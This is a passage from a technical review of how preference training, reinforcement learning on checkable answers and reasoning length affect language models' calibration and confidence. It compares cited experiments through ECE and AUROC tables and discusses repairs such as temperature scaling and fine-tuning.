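| PPO with requests for confidence | 58.8% | 0.403 | 0.522 | 59.6% | 0.373 | 0.545 |
| PPO with corrected reward model | 60.2% | 0.315 | 0.564 | 59.6% | 0.299 | 0.559 |
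| PPO with corrected reward calculation | 59.7% | 0.271 | 0.558 | 59.7% | 0.324 | 0.568 |

Leng and colleagues' results don't support their claim that ordinary PPO made calibration worse. Across the 24 comparisons with supervised fine-tuning, accuracy rose in 21 and ECE improved in 13. Average ECE improved for Llama and stayed the same for Mistral. AUROC fell in 15 comparisons, though the average change was tiny for Llama and small for Mistral.

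Llama's better ECE came from its higher accuracy. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy plus ECE, and models that are overconfident almost everywhere, as these were, are close to that limit. By this estimate, Llama's average confidence was about 94% after supervised fine-tuning and 95% after ordinary PPO. It was already extremely overconfident before preference training, so PPO had little room to make it worse.

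The reward models' bias also had little opportunity to affect ordinary PPO, because the training prompts never asked for a confidence rating. Leng and colleagues ran another version with the same uncorrected reward model, in which a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a rating. Llama's average confidence rose to about 99%, and its ECE rose to 0.403. Its AUROC fell to 0.522, and in three of the 12 tests it was exactly 0.5, the score of a model that always gives the same rating.

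This is the best evidence in the experiment that preference training can harm both calibration and discrimination while accuracy rises. The comparison with ordinary PPO isolates the effect of the requests for confidence, since the reward model and the other prompts were the same. But Mistral hardly changed, so even a strongly biased reward doesn't always have a large effect. Mistral's training used a lower learning rate and a stronger penalty for diverging from the starting model, either of which might explain the difference.

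### The two corrections

One correction that Leng and colleagues proposed is to retrain the reward model on answers shown with both high and low stated confidence. The model is trained to score the high-confidence version higher when the answer is good and the low-confidence version higher when it is worse. After this training, the Llama reward model scored the high-confidence version higher for 64% of the better answers and 38% of the worse ones, down from 97% and 94%. When no confidence was stated, it still picked the better answer about as often as before.

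The other correction leaves the reward model alone. During training, a program removes the confidence line before the reward model scores the answer, then compares that score, $\hat r$, with a running average of recent scores, $\bar r$. If $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the final reward is

$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

If the model states 90% confidence, an answer that scores one point above average earns a bonus of 0.8, and an answer one point below average loses 0.8.

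Both corrections lowered ECE in both models, and accuracy was at least as high as with ordinary PPO. They also kept most of PPO's improvement in conversation. On MT-Bench, where a stronger model grades replies out of 10, Llama scored 7.34 before PPO, 8.00 after ordinary PPO, 8.05 with the corrected reward model and 7.87 with the corrected calculation.

The best average ECE was still 0.27, which is very poor. AUROC stayed around 0.56, so the corrected models' confidence scores were hardly better than before at separating right answers from wrong ones. The correction mainly lowered confidence across all answers, like subtracting points from Clara's percentages in the exam example.

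The second correction doesn't reward honest probabilities either. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of scoring one point above average and a 40% chance of scoring one point below. The expected difference from average is 0.2 points, so stating 60% confidence earns an expected bonus of 0.04 and stating 100% earns 0.20. Like the simple payment rule in the section on scoring, the correction rewards exaggerated confidence. It also treats a high reward as proof that an answer is correct, although a reward model may give a high reward to a well-written mistake.

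Leng and colleagues had more success when they adapted the first correction to DPO. They further trained a Mistral model that had already been through DPO. Averaged over the same 12 tests, its ECE fell from 0.362 to 0.224, its AUROC rose from 0.558 to 0.633, and its accuracy rose by a point. Training on the same extra pairs without the confidence ratings produced more than half of the improvement in ECE, but the rise in AUROC depended mostly on the ratings.

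### Uncertainty about the answer and about its format

He and colleagues locate the problem in how training teaches a model to present its answers. A model that gives option B a low probability may doubt that B is right, or it may simply be about to write "Let's think step by step" instead of a letter. They separate these two kinds of uncertainty in a formula, where $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer and $F$ the format:

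$$p(y\mid x)=\underbrace{p(y\mid x,F)}_{\text{answer}}\times\underbrace{p(F\mid x)}_{\text{format}}$$

Suppose a base model starts its answer to a multiple-choice question with a letter 40% of the time, and when it does, the letter is B 70% of the time. The probability of B is then $0.4\times0.7=28\%$. If B is correct on 70% of such questions, the model looks badly underconfident, even though its 70% is perfectly calibrated. Training it to always start with a letter would raise the probability of B to 70% and remove the apparent underconfidence. But if the same training also raises B's share among the letters above 70%, the model becomes overconfident.

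He et al. found this pattern in base Llama models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, on seven sets of multiple-choice questions. Without worked examples, the base models often put little probability on any of the answer letters and were underconfident. Five examples in the prompt got them to answer with a letter, and the larger models were then well calibrated. The chat versions, Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat, were overconfident with or without examples, and their average ECE was higher than the base models' at every size. Their advantage in accuracy shrank as the models got larger and sometimes reversed, so the largest chat models were less well calibrated with little or no gain in accuracy.

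They also trained Llama 13B to judge whether two questions had the same meaning, and tested it on MMLU. It answered in the form "(A)", where the opening bracket was part of the format and the letter was its choice. A version trained only on its probability for the bracket stayed about as accurate and well calibrated on MMLU as the base model given five examples. Versions trained on the letter, with or without the bracket, became overconfident.

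The experiment shows that a model can learn a useful format without losing its calibration. However, it used supervised fine-tuning, so it can't show that preference training does damage in the same way. He and colleagues compared successive training stages in 7-billion-parameter models and found that confidence rose at both the supervised and preference stages. Vicuna learned by imitating chatbot conversations and had no preference training. These results fit Zhu and colleagues' finding that much of the damage can happen before preference training starts.

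The method is also hard to apply outside multiple-choice tests. He and colleagues acknowledge that no single token marks where the format ends and the answer begins in a sentence such as "The bridge was probably designed by Eiffel".

The base model can be used to improve its chat version's calibration. He et al. used five examples per subject to find how much to flatten Llama 2 Chat 70B's probabilities so that they resembled the base model's. Averaged over MMLU's 57 subjects, ECE fell from 0.174 to 0.096. Flattening the probabilities by the same amount for every subject, using a value suggested by Kadavath et al., lowered it to 0.112. Such a simple adjustment couldn't work this well if post-training had scrambled the probabilities instead of mostly making them too extreme.

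### Confidence in a model's own answers

The chat format itself may add to the problem. Developers wrap conversations in markers that show which text came from the user and which from the assistant, and earlier studies had usually tested base models without these markers and chat models with them. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the two effects by testing chat models both ways on MMLU. They used six pairs of open models:

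| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat version with markers | ECE, base | ECE, chat version without markers | ECE, chat version with markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
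| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Post-training raised ECE by an average of 0.13, and the markers added another 0.03. Accuracy on the same questions rose in every pair, by an average of 4.8 points. The comparison can't separate the effect of preference training from that of supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

Fifteen of the 18 published accuracies are exact multiples of 1/285, so the sample was probably only 285 questions, or five per subject. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.05 on a test of that size, so the base models were about as well calibrated as the test could detect. Most of the increases in ECE are far too large to be due to chance, but the one for Llama 3.1 70B could be.

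These scores also aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they scored all four options, as OpenAI did, but Gemma 3 4B's ECE of 0.42 matches its error rate, as it would if only its chosen answers were scored and it gave them nearly 100% confidence. At that confidence, scoring all four options would give about 0.21. It is fairer to compare these scores with the 15 points of overconfidence estimated above for GPT-4's chosen answers, which puts GPT-4 near the middle of the six.

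They didn't report discrimination, but their Brier scores provide some evidence about it. If the scores cover the chosen answers, the formula in the section on scoring gives a lower limit on resolution, because the reliability term can't be less than the square of ECE. This limit is between 0.04 and 0.07 for the base models and between 0.005 and 0.04 for the chat versions. These figures suggest a loss of discrimination but don't prove one, because the real values could be higher.

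Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether a model is more confident in answers presented as its own. They showed it a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They varied only the markers that showed whether the answer came from the assistant or the user. They measured confidence as P(True), as a percentage and as a phrase from "very low" to "very high".

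Averaged over the six models, attributing the answer to the assistant raised confidence by 16 points on P(True), 18 on percentages and 27 on phrases. ECE rose by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26, respectively. GPT-5.2 had the same bias, with confidence higher by 8, 11 and 22 points. Sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with their users, should have had the opposite effect and made the models more confident in the user's answers.

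Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this ownership bias, and suggest that a model takes the fact that it gave an answer as evidence that it was confident. That would be reasonable if the model had chosen the answer, but in the main experiment the researchers put each of the four options into the assistant's turn, including ones the model would never have picked. The result therefore shows the effect of labelling an answer as the model's own, regardless of who wrote it.

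One recommendation is to move a model's answer into the user's turn before asking for its confidence. On MMLU, three-quarters of the proposed answers were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence, including this change, would tend to improve ECE. The confidences for each question's four answers should add up to 100%, but depending on the method, they added up to between 198% and 315% in the assistant's turn and between 135% and 243% in the user's. A model that is usually right might become underconfident if the same change lowered its confidence in the answers it actually gives by 20 points.

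The method also helped on questions without listed options, where that objection is weaker. When the answer appeared in the user's turn, ECE was 0.08 to 0.14 lower on school mathematics and 0.06 to 0.18 lower on open-ended MMLU questions. These figures are averages, and the effect varied widely between models. For Qwen3 30B on mathematics, the change was about 0.01 or less.

This evidence does not show that preference training causes the bias. Base models have no assistant's turn, so they could not serve as a baseline, and a model could also learn the bias from supervised examples in which the assistant never expresses doubt about its own answers.

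### Did accuracy rise where calibration fell?

Among these comparisons, only some combine a gain in accuracy with a loss of calibration on the same questions:

| Comparison | Did accuracy rise? | Did confidence rise? | Did the gap widen? | Did discrimination fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4, token probability | Not on multiple-choice exams | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| He and colleagues: Llama and its chat versions, token probability | Not consistently | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
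| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues: six pairs, token probability | Yes | Yes, by about 20 points | Yes | Probably |
| Leng and colleagues: ordinary PPO, stated confidence | Yes | By about one point | No | Hardly |
| Leng and colleagues: PPO with requests for confidence, Llama | Yes | Yes, to about 99% | Slightly | Yes |

The six pairs are the clearest examples of a capability boost that worsened calibration, but they can't isolate the effect of preference training. Leng and colleagues' ordinary PPO does isolate it, and it didn't worsen calibration. They measured stated confidence but not token probabilities, which the training may still have sharpened. In the Mistral model that Nakkiran and colleagues tested, however, DPO made agreement among sampled answers a much worse guide to accuracy. Sharpening would have this effect, because a model that puts 94.5% of its probability on one answer will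 give that answer nearly every time.

A better model can, however, be much better calibrated than its predecessor. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on questions for the American medical licensing exam, answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers at a similar level were right only 55% of the time. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's graphs, because GPT-4 could have been better calibrated than GPT-3.5 and still worse calibrated than its own base model.

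Tian and colleagues found that GPT models' stated confidence was better calibrated than agreement among their samples. This is also encouraging, because it suggests that a model can retain some information about its own reliability after its probabilities have become too sharp. But they didn't measure stated confidence before preference training, so they couldn't tell whether its calibration had worsened too. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' six pairs, stated confidence was worse calibrated in the chat versions. When the models gave a percentage for each of the four options, average ECE was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the chat versions with markers.

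## Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers clearly raises accuracy on the tasks it trains, which are mostly mathematics and programming. This makes it the closest equivalent in model training to a drug that improves human performance. Several papers conclude that it also makes models overconfident, but calibration error fell in the two most detailed comparisons.

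### What the reward does and doesn't teach

The usual method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts a question several times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. A program gives each attempt a reward $r_i$, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each attempt then gets a score relative to the rest of its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

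Here $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ its standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in attempts with positive scores and lowers it for tokens in attempts with negative scores, with a limit on how much one update can change these probabilities. The updated model then makes new attempts. If all eight attempts are right, or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

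*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that this reward does not depend on how confident the model is. On average, training therefore pushes stated confidence neither up nor down, and any lasting change is a side effect. Adding a Brier term would reward the model for stating confidence that matches its chance of being correct, as the next section explains.

The reward does make guessing better than saying "I don't know", as the first section explained. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, developed that argument for benchmarks. They proved that it holds whatever the test-taker believes about the answer, and found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. An answer with a probability $p$ of being right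 then earns on average

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$, so guessing raises the expected score only above the threshold. The penalty for a mistake is nine points at a threshold of 0.9 and three points at 0.75 (the paper prints two, which would put the threshold at two-thirds).

Token probabilities are different, because the reward pushes them towards extremes. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on seven tasks and also on judging its own answers. It had to judge each answer "yes" or "no", and its confidence was the probability of "yes", much as in P(True). Suppose 60% of a certain kind of answer are right, and the model replies "yes" with probability $q$. Its average reward is

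$$0.6q+0.4(1-q)=0.4+0.2q$$

which is highest when $q$ is 1. Under the log loss of supervised fine-tuning, the best $q$ is 0.6.

The results on trivia questions fit this closely. Xie and colleagues sorted the answers into ten equal groups by confidence, and the table shows four of the middle groups.

| Group | Accuracy after GRPO | Confidence after GRPO | Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning | Confidence after supervised fine-tuning |
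|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4th | 30% | 0% | 23% | 31% |
| 5th | 44% | 1% | 44% | 46% |
| 6th | 67% | 96% | 64% | 64% |
| 7th | 79% | 100% | 81% | 78% |

After GRPO, confidence jumped from almost 0% to almost 100% as accuracy passed 50%. The starting model, which had already been through reinforcement learning, had a similar jump at lower accuracy, from 23% confidence in a group with 24% accuracy to 98% in one with 34%. GRPO therefore didn't create the jump but moved it to 50% accuracy, the point implied by the reward.

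### Calibration before and after training

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues compared the same two kinds of training in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The models either answered multiple-choice questions that needed common sense or classified messages as safe or unsafe. For each task, the researchers trained the models on 500 examples from one data set and tested them on that set and another. They measured confidence as the token probability of the final choice. The three models and four tests give 12 combinations, which the table averages alongside the seven tasks from Xie and colleagues.

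| Study and training | Accuracy | ECE | Type-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yaldiz: starting models | 80.1% | 0.182 | 0.69 |
| Yaldiz: supervised fine-tuning | 83.2% | 0.063 | 0.76 |
| Yaldiz: GRPO | 86.0% | 0.133 | 0.67 |
| Yaldiz: GRPO with calibration term | 86.3% | 0.085 | 0.77 |
| Xie: starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.81 |
| Xie: supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.88 |
| Xie: GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.81 |
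| Xie: DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.79 |

(The AUROC figures from Yaldiz and colleagues cover only the six safety tests.)

In Yaldiz and colleagues' experiment, GRPO raised accuracy and lowered ECE in all 12 combinations. Adding accuracy and ECE, as for Llama in the previous section, puts the models' average confidence at about 98% before training and 99% after. ECE therefore fell because the models were right more often, not because they became more cautious. Xie and colleagues explain the lower ECE in their own experiment the same way.

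Both papers nevertheless present reinforcement learning as a cause of overconfidence. Xie and colleagues report in their abstract that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but the only result of theirs that supports this is a small drop in AUROC under DPO. Supervised fine-tuning did produce much better calibration than GRPO in both experiments, but this shows only that GRPO failed to fix calibration that could have been fixed, not that it made calibration worse.

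Neither experiment started with a well-calibrated model, so they can't show how much reinforcement learning harms the calibration of one. Yaldiz and colleagues expect it to make well-calibrated models overconfident too, because each reward for a correct choice raises that choice's probability further, but they didn't test this.

The evidence on discrimination is mixed. On the two safety tests, the smallest model's AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.57 and from 0.69 to 0.56, while the largest model's rose from 0.72 to 0.77 and from 0.66 to 0.76. The smallest model's losses are large and occurred while its accuracy rose. But when nearly every confidence is above 99%, AUROC depends on differences in confidence that no user would notice.

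The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is also confounded, because the fine-tuned models gave their choice immediately while the GRPO models reasoned first, and reasoning changes what the token probability measures. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 reasoned answers per question from the starting models. The final choice, right or wrong, had a probability above 99% in 95% to 99.9% of these answers, depending on the model and task. When they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different choice, the model switched its choice at least 92% of the time and was still nearly certain.

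After a model reasons, the probability it assigns to its final answer letter mostly reflects how clearly the reasoning points to that letter, so the probability can be high even when the reasoning is wrong.

Yaldiz and colleagues' remedy trains the reasoning with GRPO and the final choice separately with log loss. The target is 100% for the model's choice if it is right, and an equal probability for every option if it is wrong. This lowered ECE by about a third without reducing average accuracy, and raised average AUROC from 0.67 to 0.77. However, the average target is still higher than the probability that the choice is right. For a choice that is right with probability $p$ among $K$ options, the average target is $p+(1-p)/K$, so a two-option choice that is right 60% of the time has an average target of 80%.

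Xie and colleagues report the more encouraging result, because they started with a model that had already been through reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning raised its accuracy by almost four points, cut ECE by four-fifths and improved discrimination. For mathematics and trivia, they trained the model on its own correct answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, training on the model's own solutions raised accuracy from 92.5% to 94.6%, while training on the solutions supplied with the problems cut it to 83.1%.

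The repair also had practical value. In one test, the model looked up documents only when its confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the lookup rate from 2% to 84% after fine-tuning, but only from 25% to 31% before it. However, Xie and colleagues trained and tested on the same seven tasks, so the repair may work less well on unfamiliar ones.

### Is there a built-in conflict?

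In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that accuracy and calibration are fundamentally opposed. They offer a proof that, in an overconfident model, a step that raises accuracy also increases calibration error. If this were right, it would support the strongest version of the claim that capability gains harm calibration.

But the proof holds accuracy fixed when deriving the change in calibration. Suppose a model has 95% confidence in its right attempts and 85% in its wrong ones. If training shifts ten points of probability from wrong attempts to right ones, accuracy rises by ten points and average confidence by only one, so overconfidence falls by nine points. Training can therefore increase overconfidence only if it also raises the confidence the model attaches to each attempt.

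An experiment by Ma and colleagues suggests that reinforcement learning on checkable answers sometimes degrades calibration. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tested it on problems from a 2024 American mathematics contest. Average confidence rose from about 88% to over 98%. Calibration error, which they measured only in groups of answers where confidence exceeded accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Higher accuracy should have lowered that figure, so the increase is the clearest sign of harm among the three experiments. This test is also the smallest of the three, with only 30 problems. The model attempted each problem eight times, so the 240 answers are not independent.

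### Abstaining from unanswerable questions

Some questions cannot be answered, such as how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the dog's weight isn't stated. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collected over 35,000 such questions from 20 data sets and measured how often models declined to give a definite answer.

One study tested the Tülu 3 models at each stage of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training mostly increased abstention, except on questions with missing details. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers then reduced abstention, which fits the argument that right-or-wrong rewards discourage models from saying "I don't know".

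In the paper's best-known result, two reasoning models abstained 24% less, on average, than the models they came from. Both had learned by imitating written reasoning, which is supervised fine-tuning. The result is often taken as further evidence against reinforcement learning, but it doesn't concern that method.

In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) also found that imitation alone can cause this. An ordinary 14-billion-parameter Qwen model left 1,136 factual questions unanswered. A version that had imitated the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 left 102, and one trained with reinforcement learning left 103. At 32 billion parameters, the counts were 2,492, 76 and 63, in the same order. On questions all the models attempted, the reinforcement-learning versions were slightly better calibrated than the imitators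 but worse calibrated than the ordinary models.

Whether a model abstains depends on its confidence and on how much confidence it needs before it will answer. Suppose a model answers 60 questions at 90% confidence, gets 54 right and says "I don't know" to another 40. After training, it guesses at those 40 and gets eight right. Its calibration is still perfect if it gives each guess 20% confidence, but much worse if it gives each guess 90%. A test that only counts abstentions gives the same result in both cases.

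Some of the drop in abstention seems to come from a reduced willingness to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed doubt while working on a question but still gave a definite answer. An instruction describing when not to answer increased abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models internally register that a problem has no solution but don't state this in their answers.

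### Does reasoning at length improve confidence?

Reinforcement learning often produces models that reason at length before answering, so comparing them with ordinary models mixes the effects of the training with those of the extra reasoning. In Tu and colleagues' test, for example, DeepSeek-R1 was much better calibrated than DeepSeek-V3, with an ECE of 0.32 rather than 0.50. Its accuracy was only seven points higher, so it must also have been less confident. But the improvement in calibration may come from R1's extra reasoning rather than its training.

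Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, come closest to separating the two. They compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families on six sets of 1,000 questions. They asked each model to place its confidence in one of ten bands, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. However, the paper prints identical results for two models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode. Without the Qwen3 results, the count is 27 of 30.

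Their other experiments changed the amount of reasoning without changing the model. They showed an ordinary Qwen2.5 model three examples of long reasoning to copy. They also took R1-Distill-Qwen, a Qwen2.5 model that had imitated R1, and made it answer with no reasoning. These are the results on trivia questions:

| Model | ECE with little or no reasoning | ECE with long reasoning | AUROC with little or no reasoning | AUROC with long reasoning |
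|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.135 | 0.091 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.150 | 0.042 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

Long reasoning improved calibration and discrimination in both models, although accuracy rose by three points in one and not at all in the other. The extra training gave no benefit when the model couldn't reason. With long reasoning, the training improved calibration but not discrimination. Long reasoning also helped both models on a harder set of factual questions, and the model with the extra training gained more.

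The same paper allows a rough test of reinforcement learning itself, because OR1-Preview is R1-Distill-Qwen trained with reinforcement learning, and both models reason at length. On the trivia questions, ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.052 and AUROC from 0.78 to 0.80. On the harder factual questions, ECE rose from 0.195 to 0.219 and AUROC from 0.75 to 0.76. This stage of training therefore made little difference to how well stated confidence tracked correctness.

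Considering alternative answers seems to help calibration. When Yoon and colleagues edited R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning to remove the alternative answers it had explored, ECE on trivia rose from 0.042 to 0.161 and AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.73. Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" also made the model overconfident, but its AUROC rose to 0.84. Removing the part where it explicitly assessed its confidence had little effect.

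Other studies report that longer reasoning increases overconfidence. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash's overconfidence about climate statements grew from 6 to 21 points as its reasoning allowance rose from zero to 384 tokens. On questions about cancer hazards, it grew from 16 to 36 points. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that raising reasoning effort from low to high increased ECE by seven points for OpenAI's o3-mini and two for Claude. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026), which considers allowances of up to about 2,000 tokens, also concludes that longer reasoning causes overconfidence.

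Differences in measurement explain part of this conflict. The Gemini study asked the model how confident experts were in a statement and compared its reply with the experts' own rating. A model can overestimate the experts' certainty without being overconfident in its own answers, so this comparison doesn't measure calibration in the usual sense. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* based part of its analysis on questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort. Confidence on those questions can rise without any loss of calibration across the whole test.

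The amount of reasoning also matters. Yoon and colleagues mainly compared long reasoning with little or none. When they forced reasoning models to continue after the models would have stopped, calibration didn't reliably improve. Some reasoning may therefore help a model notice alternatives, while further reasoning may only add support for an answer it has already chosen. The difference between o3-mini and Claude suggests that models differ in when this happens.

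The choice between stated confidence and token probability may matter most. Yoon and colleagues asked models to state their confidence and found that reasoning improved calibration. Yaldiz and colleagues measured the token probability of the final answer letter, which reasoning had already raised to nearly 100%. A model could therefore look better calibrated by one measure and badly overconfident by the other on the same answers.

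## Restoring calibration without losing the gain

Suppose a training stage raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 70% but leaves it ten points overconfident. If someone can then remove the overconfidence and keep the accuracy at 70%, the overconfidence came from the training method and wasn't necessary for the extra skill. If every fix also lowered accuracy, a real conflict between accuracy and calibration would look more likely, though it might only mean that nobody had found the right method yet.

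One case of restoring calibration while keeping the capability gain is therefore enough to refute the claim that such gains must damage calibration. The best repairs also work on questions unlike those used to develop them, and improve discrimination as well as correcting average confidence. In the partial examples from earlier sections, feedback on confidence improved people's Brier scores, and supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning cut a model's calibration error while its accuracy rose. Leng and colleagues' corrected rewards mostly lowered confidence across all answers.

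### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair leaves the model alone and rescales its probabilities. A model's output layer first gives each option $i$ a score $z_i$, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same positive number $\tau$ before the conversion:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

A temperature $\tau$ above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. Researchers choose $\tau$ using questions with known answers, usually by taking the value with the lowest log loss.

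With two options, the formula raises the odds on each answer to the power $1/\tau$. In the worked example from the section on scoring, after the boost, answers at 70% confidence were right 60% of the time and answers at 90% were right 80% of the time. With $\tau=1.7$, the odds become

$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1/1.7}=1.65\qquad\left(\frac{0.9}{0.1}\right)^{1/1.7}=3.64$$

These correspond to confidences of 62% and 78%, so ECE falls from 0.10 to about 0.02. A small error remains because the 70% group needs a temperature of about 2.1 and the 90% group about 1.6.

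Accuracy stays at 70%, because the option with the higher score still gets the higher probability. Type-2 AUROC stays at 0.619, because raising odds to a positive power never changes their order. Temperature scaling could therefore help Clara from the exam example, but not Anna. Better discrimination requires changing how the subject judges individual answers, which propranolol seemed to do in people.

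With more than two answer options, temperature scaling can slightly change how questions rank by confidence. Suppose a model puts 60% on its chosen answer to one question and nearly all the rest on one other option. On another question, it puts 65% on its choice and splits the rest evenly among three other options. A temperature of 2 lowers the first confidence to about 55% and the second to 44%, which reverses their order.

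Temperature scaling works well on questions like those used to choose the temperature, but much less reliably on others. Jin, Wang and colleagues tested it in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) on four preference-trained models, using multiple-choice questions about medicine, science and general knowledge. They compared temperatures fitted on similar questions with temperatures fitted on Alpaca, the general instruction dataset described earlier.

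| Model | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE, temperature from Alpaca | ECE, temperature from similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tülu 8B | 66.8% | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna 7B | 44.7% | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59.7% | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8% | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

The temperature from Alpaca made calibration worse in two of the four models. The change of format may matter more here than the change of subject, because a temperature that suits free-text replies can be wrong for choosing among four lettered answers. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) fitted temperatures on three sets of multiple-choice questions and tested them on a fourth. ECE fell in all four of their models, from 0.118 to 0.076 on average. A study by He and colleagues likewise found that one temperature worked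 fairly well across all 57 subjects of a single exam.

The last column of the table is strong evidence that the trade-off between capability and calibration is avoidable. Rescaling with a temperature chosen on similar questions removed more than 80% of the calibration error in Llama and Mistral, and about half in Vicuna and OLMo, without changing any answers.

### Fine-tuning after preference training

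To restore calibration, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned four preference-trained models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, using log loss on the letter of the right answer. After preference training, the models had put nearly all their probability on one letter, whether or not it was correct. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so the extra training mainly lowers confidence in wrong answers.

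A second version also trains the model to predict the text of the questions, and adds a penalty for miscalibration. On each pass, a program sorts the questions into ten groups by the model's confidence, measures each group's accuracy and moves the model's confidence towards that accuracy. The table averages the results for the four models. The unfamiliar questions come from a school science test that none of the models saw during this training.

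| Method | Accuracy, familiar sets | ECE, familiar sets | Accuracy, unfamiliar set | ECE, unfamiliar set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training only | 57.8% | 0.174 | 68.1% | 0.118 |
| Temperature scaling | 57.8% | 0.080 | 68.1% | 0.076 |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 60.0% | 0.045 | 72.8% | 0.042 |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers, with penalty | 77.9% | 0.083 | 72.2% | 0.075 |

Fine-tuning on answers improved accuracy and calibration in every model, on both familiar and unfamiliar questions. It also seems to have preserved the benefits of preference training. GPT-4 chose the fine-tuned models' replies over the original models' replies between 46% and 62% of the time.

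Jin and colleagues, whose team includes four of the method's developers, later retested it on the same four model families, with much less favourable results. On familiar kinds of question, average accuracy rose from 57.8% to 66.2%, but average ECE also rose, from 0.171 to 0.241, and calibration got worse in three of the four models. They had chosen the settings for low calibration error, so careless tuning probably doesn't explain the result. The method's effect on calibration evidently depends on details of the training, which fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that a few extra passes through the data can turn a gain in calibration into a loss.

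### Is there an accuracy threshold?

Xiao and colleagues also argue that perfect calibration becomes impossible above a certain accuracy. They define a target model as the most accurate model with zero calibration error. If the target model is right 60% of the time, a model with accuracy below 60% is in the "calibratable" regime, where it could become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. A model with accuracy above 60% is in the "non-calibratable" regime, where some calibration error must remain.

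If this describes real models, a developer who pushes accuracy far enough will have to give up some calibration. But the threshold is defined as the accuracy of the most accurate perfectly calibrated model, so no perfectly calibrated model can exceed it. Developers face a trade-off only if some imperfectly calibrated model does.

The mathematics gives no reason to think so. Two of the main theorems assume that a model can represent any set of probabilities. Such a model could always put 100% on the right answer, so it would be perfectly calibrated and the threshold would be 100%. A threshold of 60% makes sense only for models with limited abilities, and Xiao and colleagues leave the threshold's value for real models as an open problem. They prove that a model above the threshold must differ from the target model by some minimum amount, but its calibration error can be smaller than that difference.

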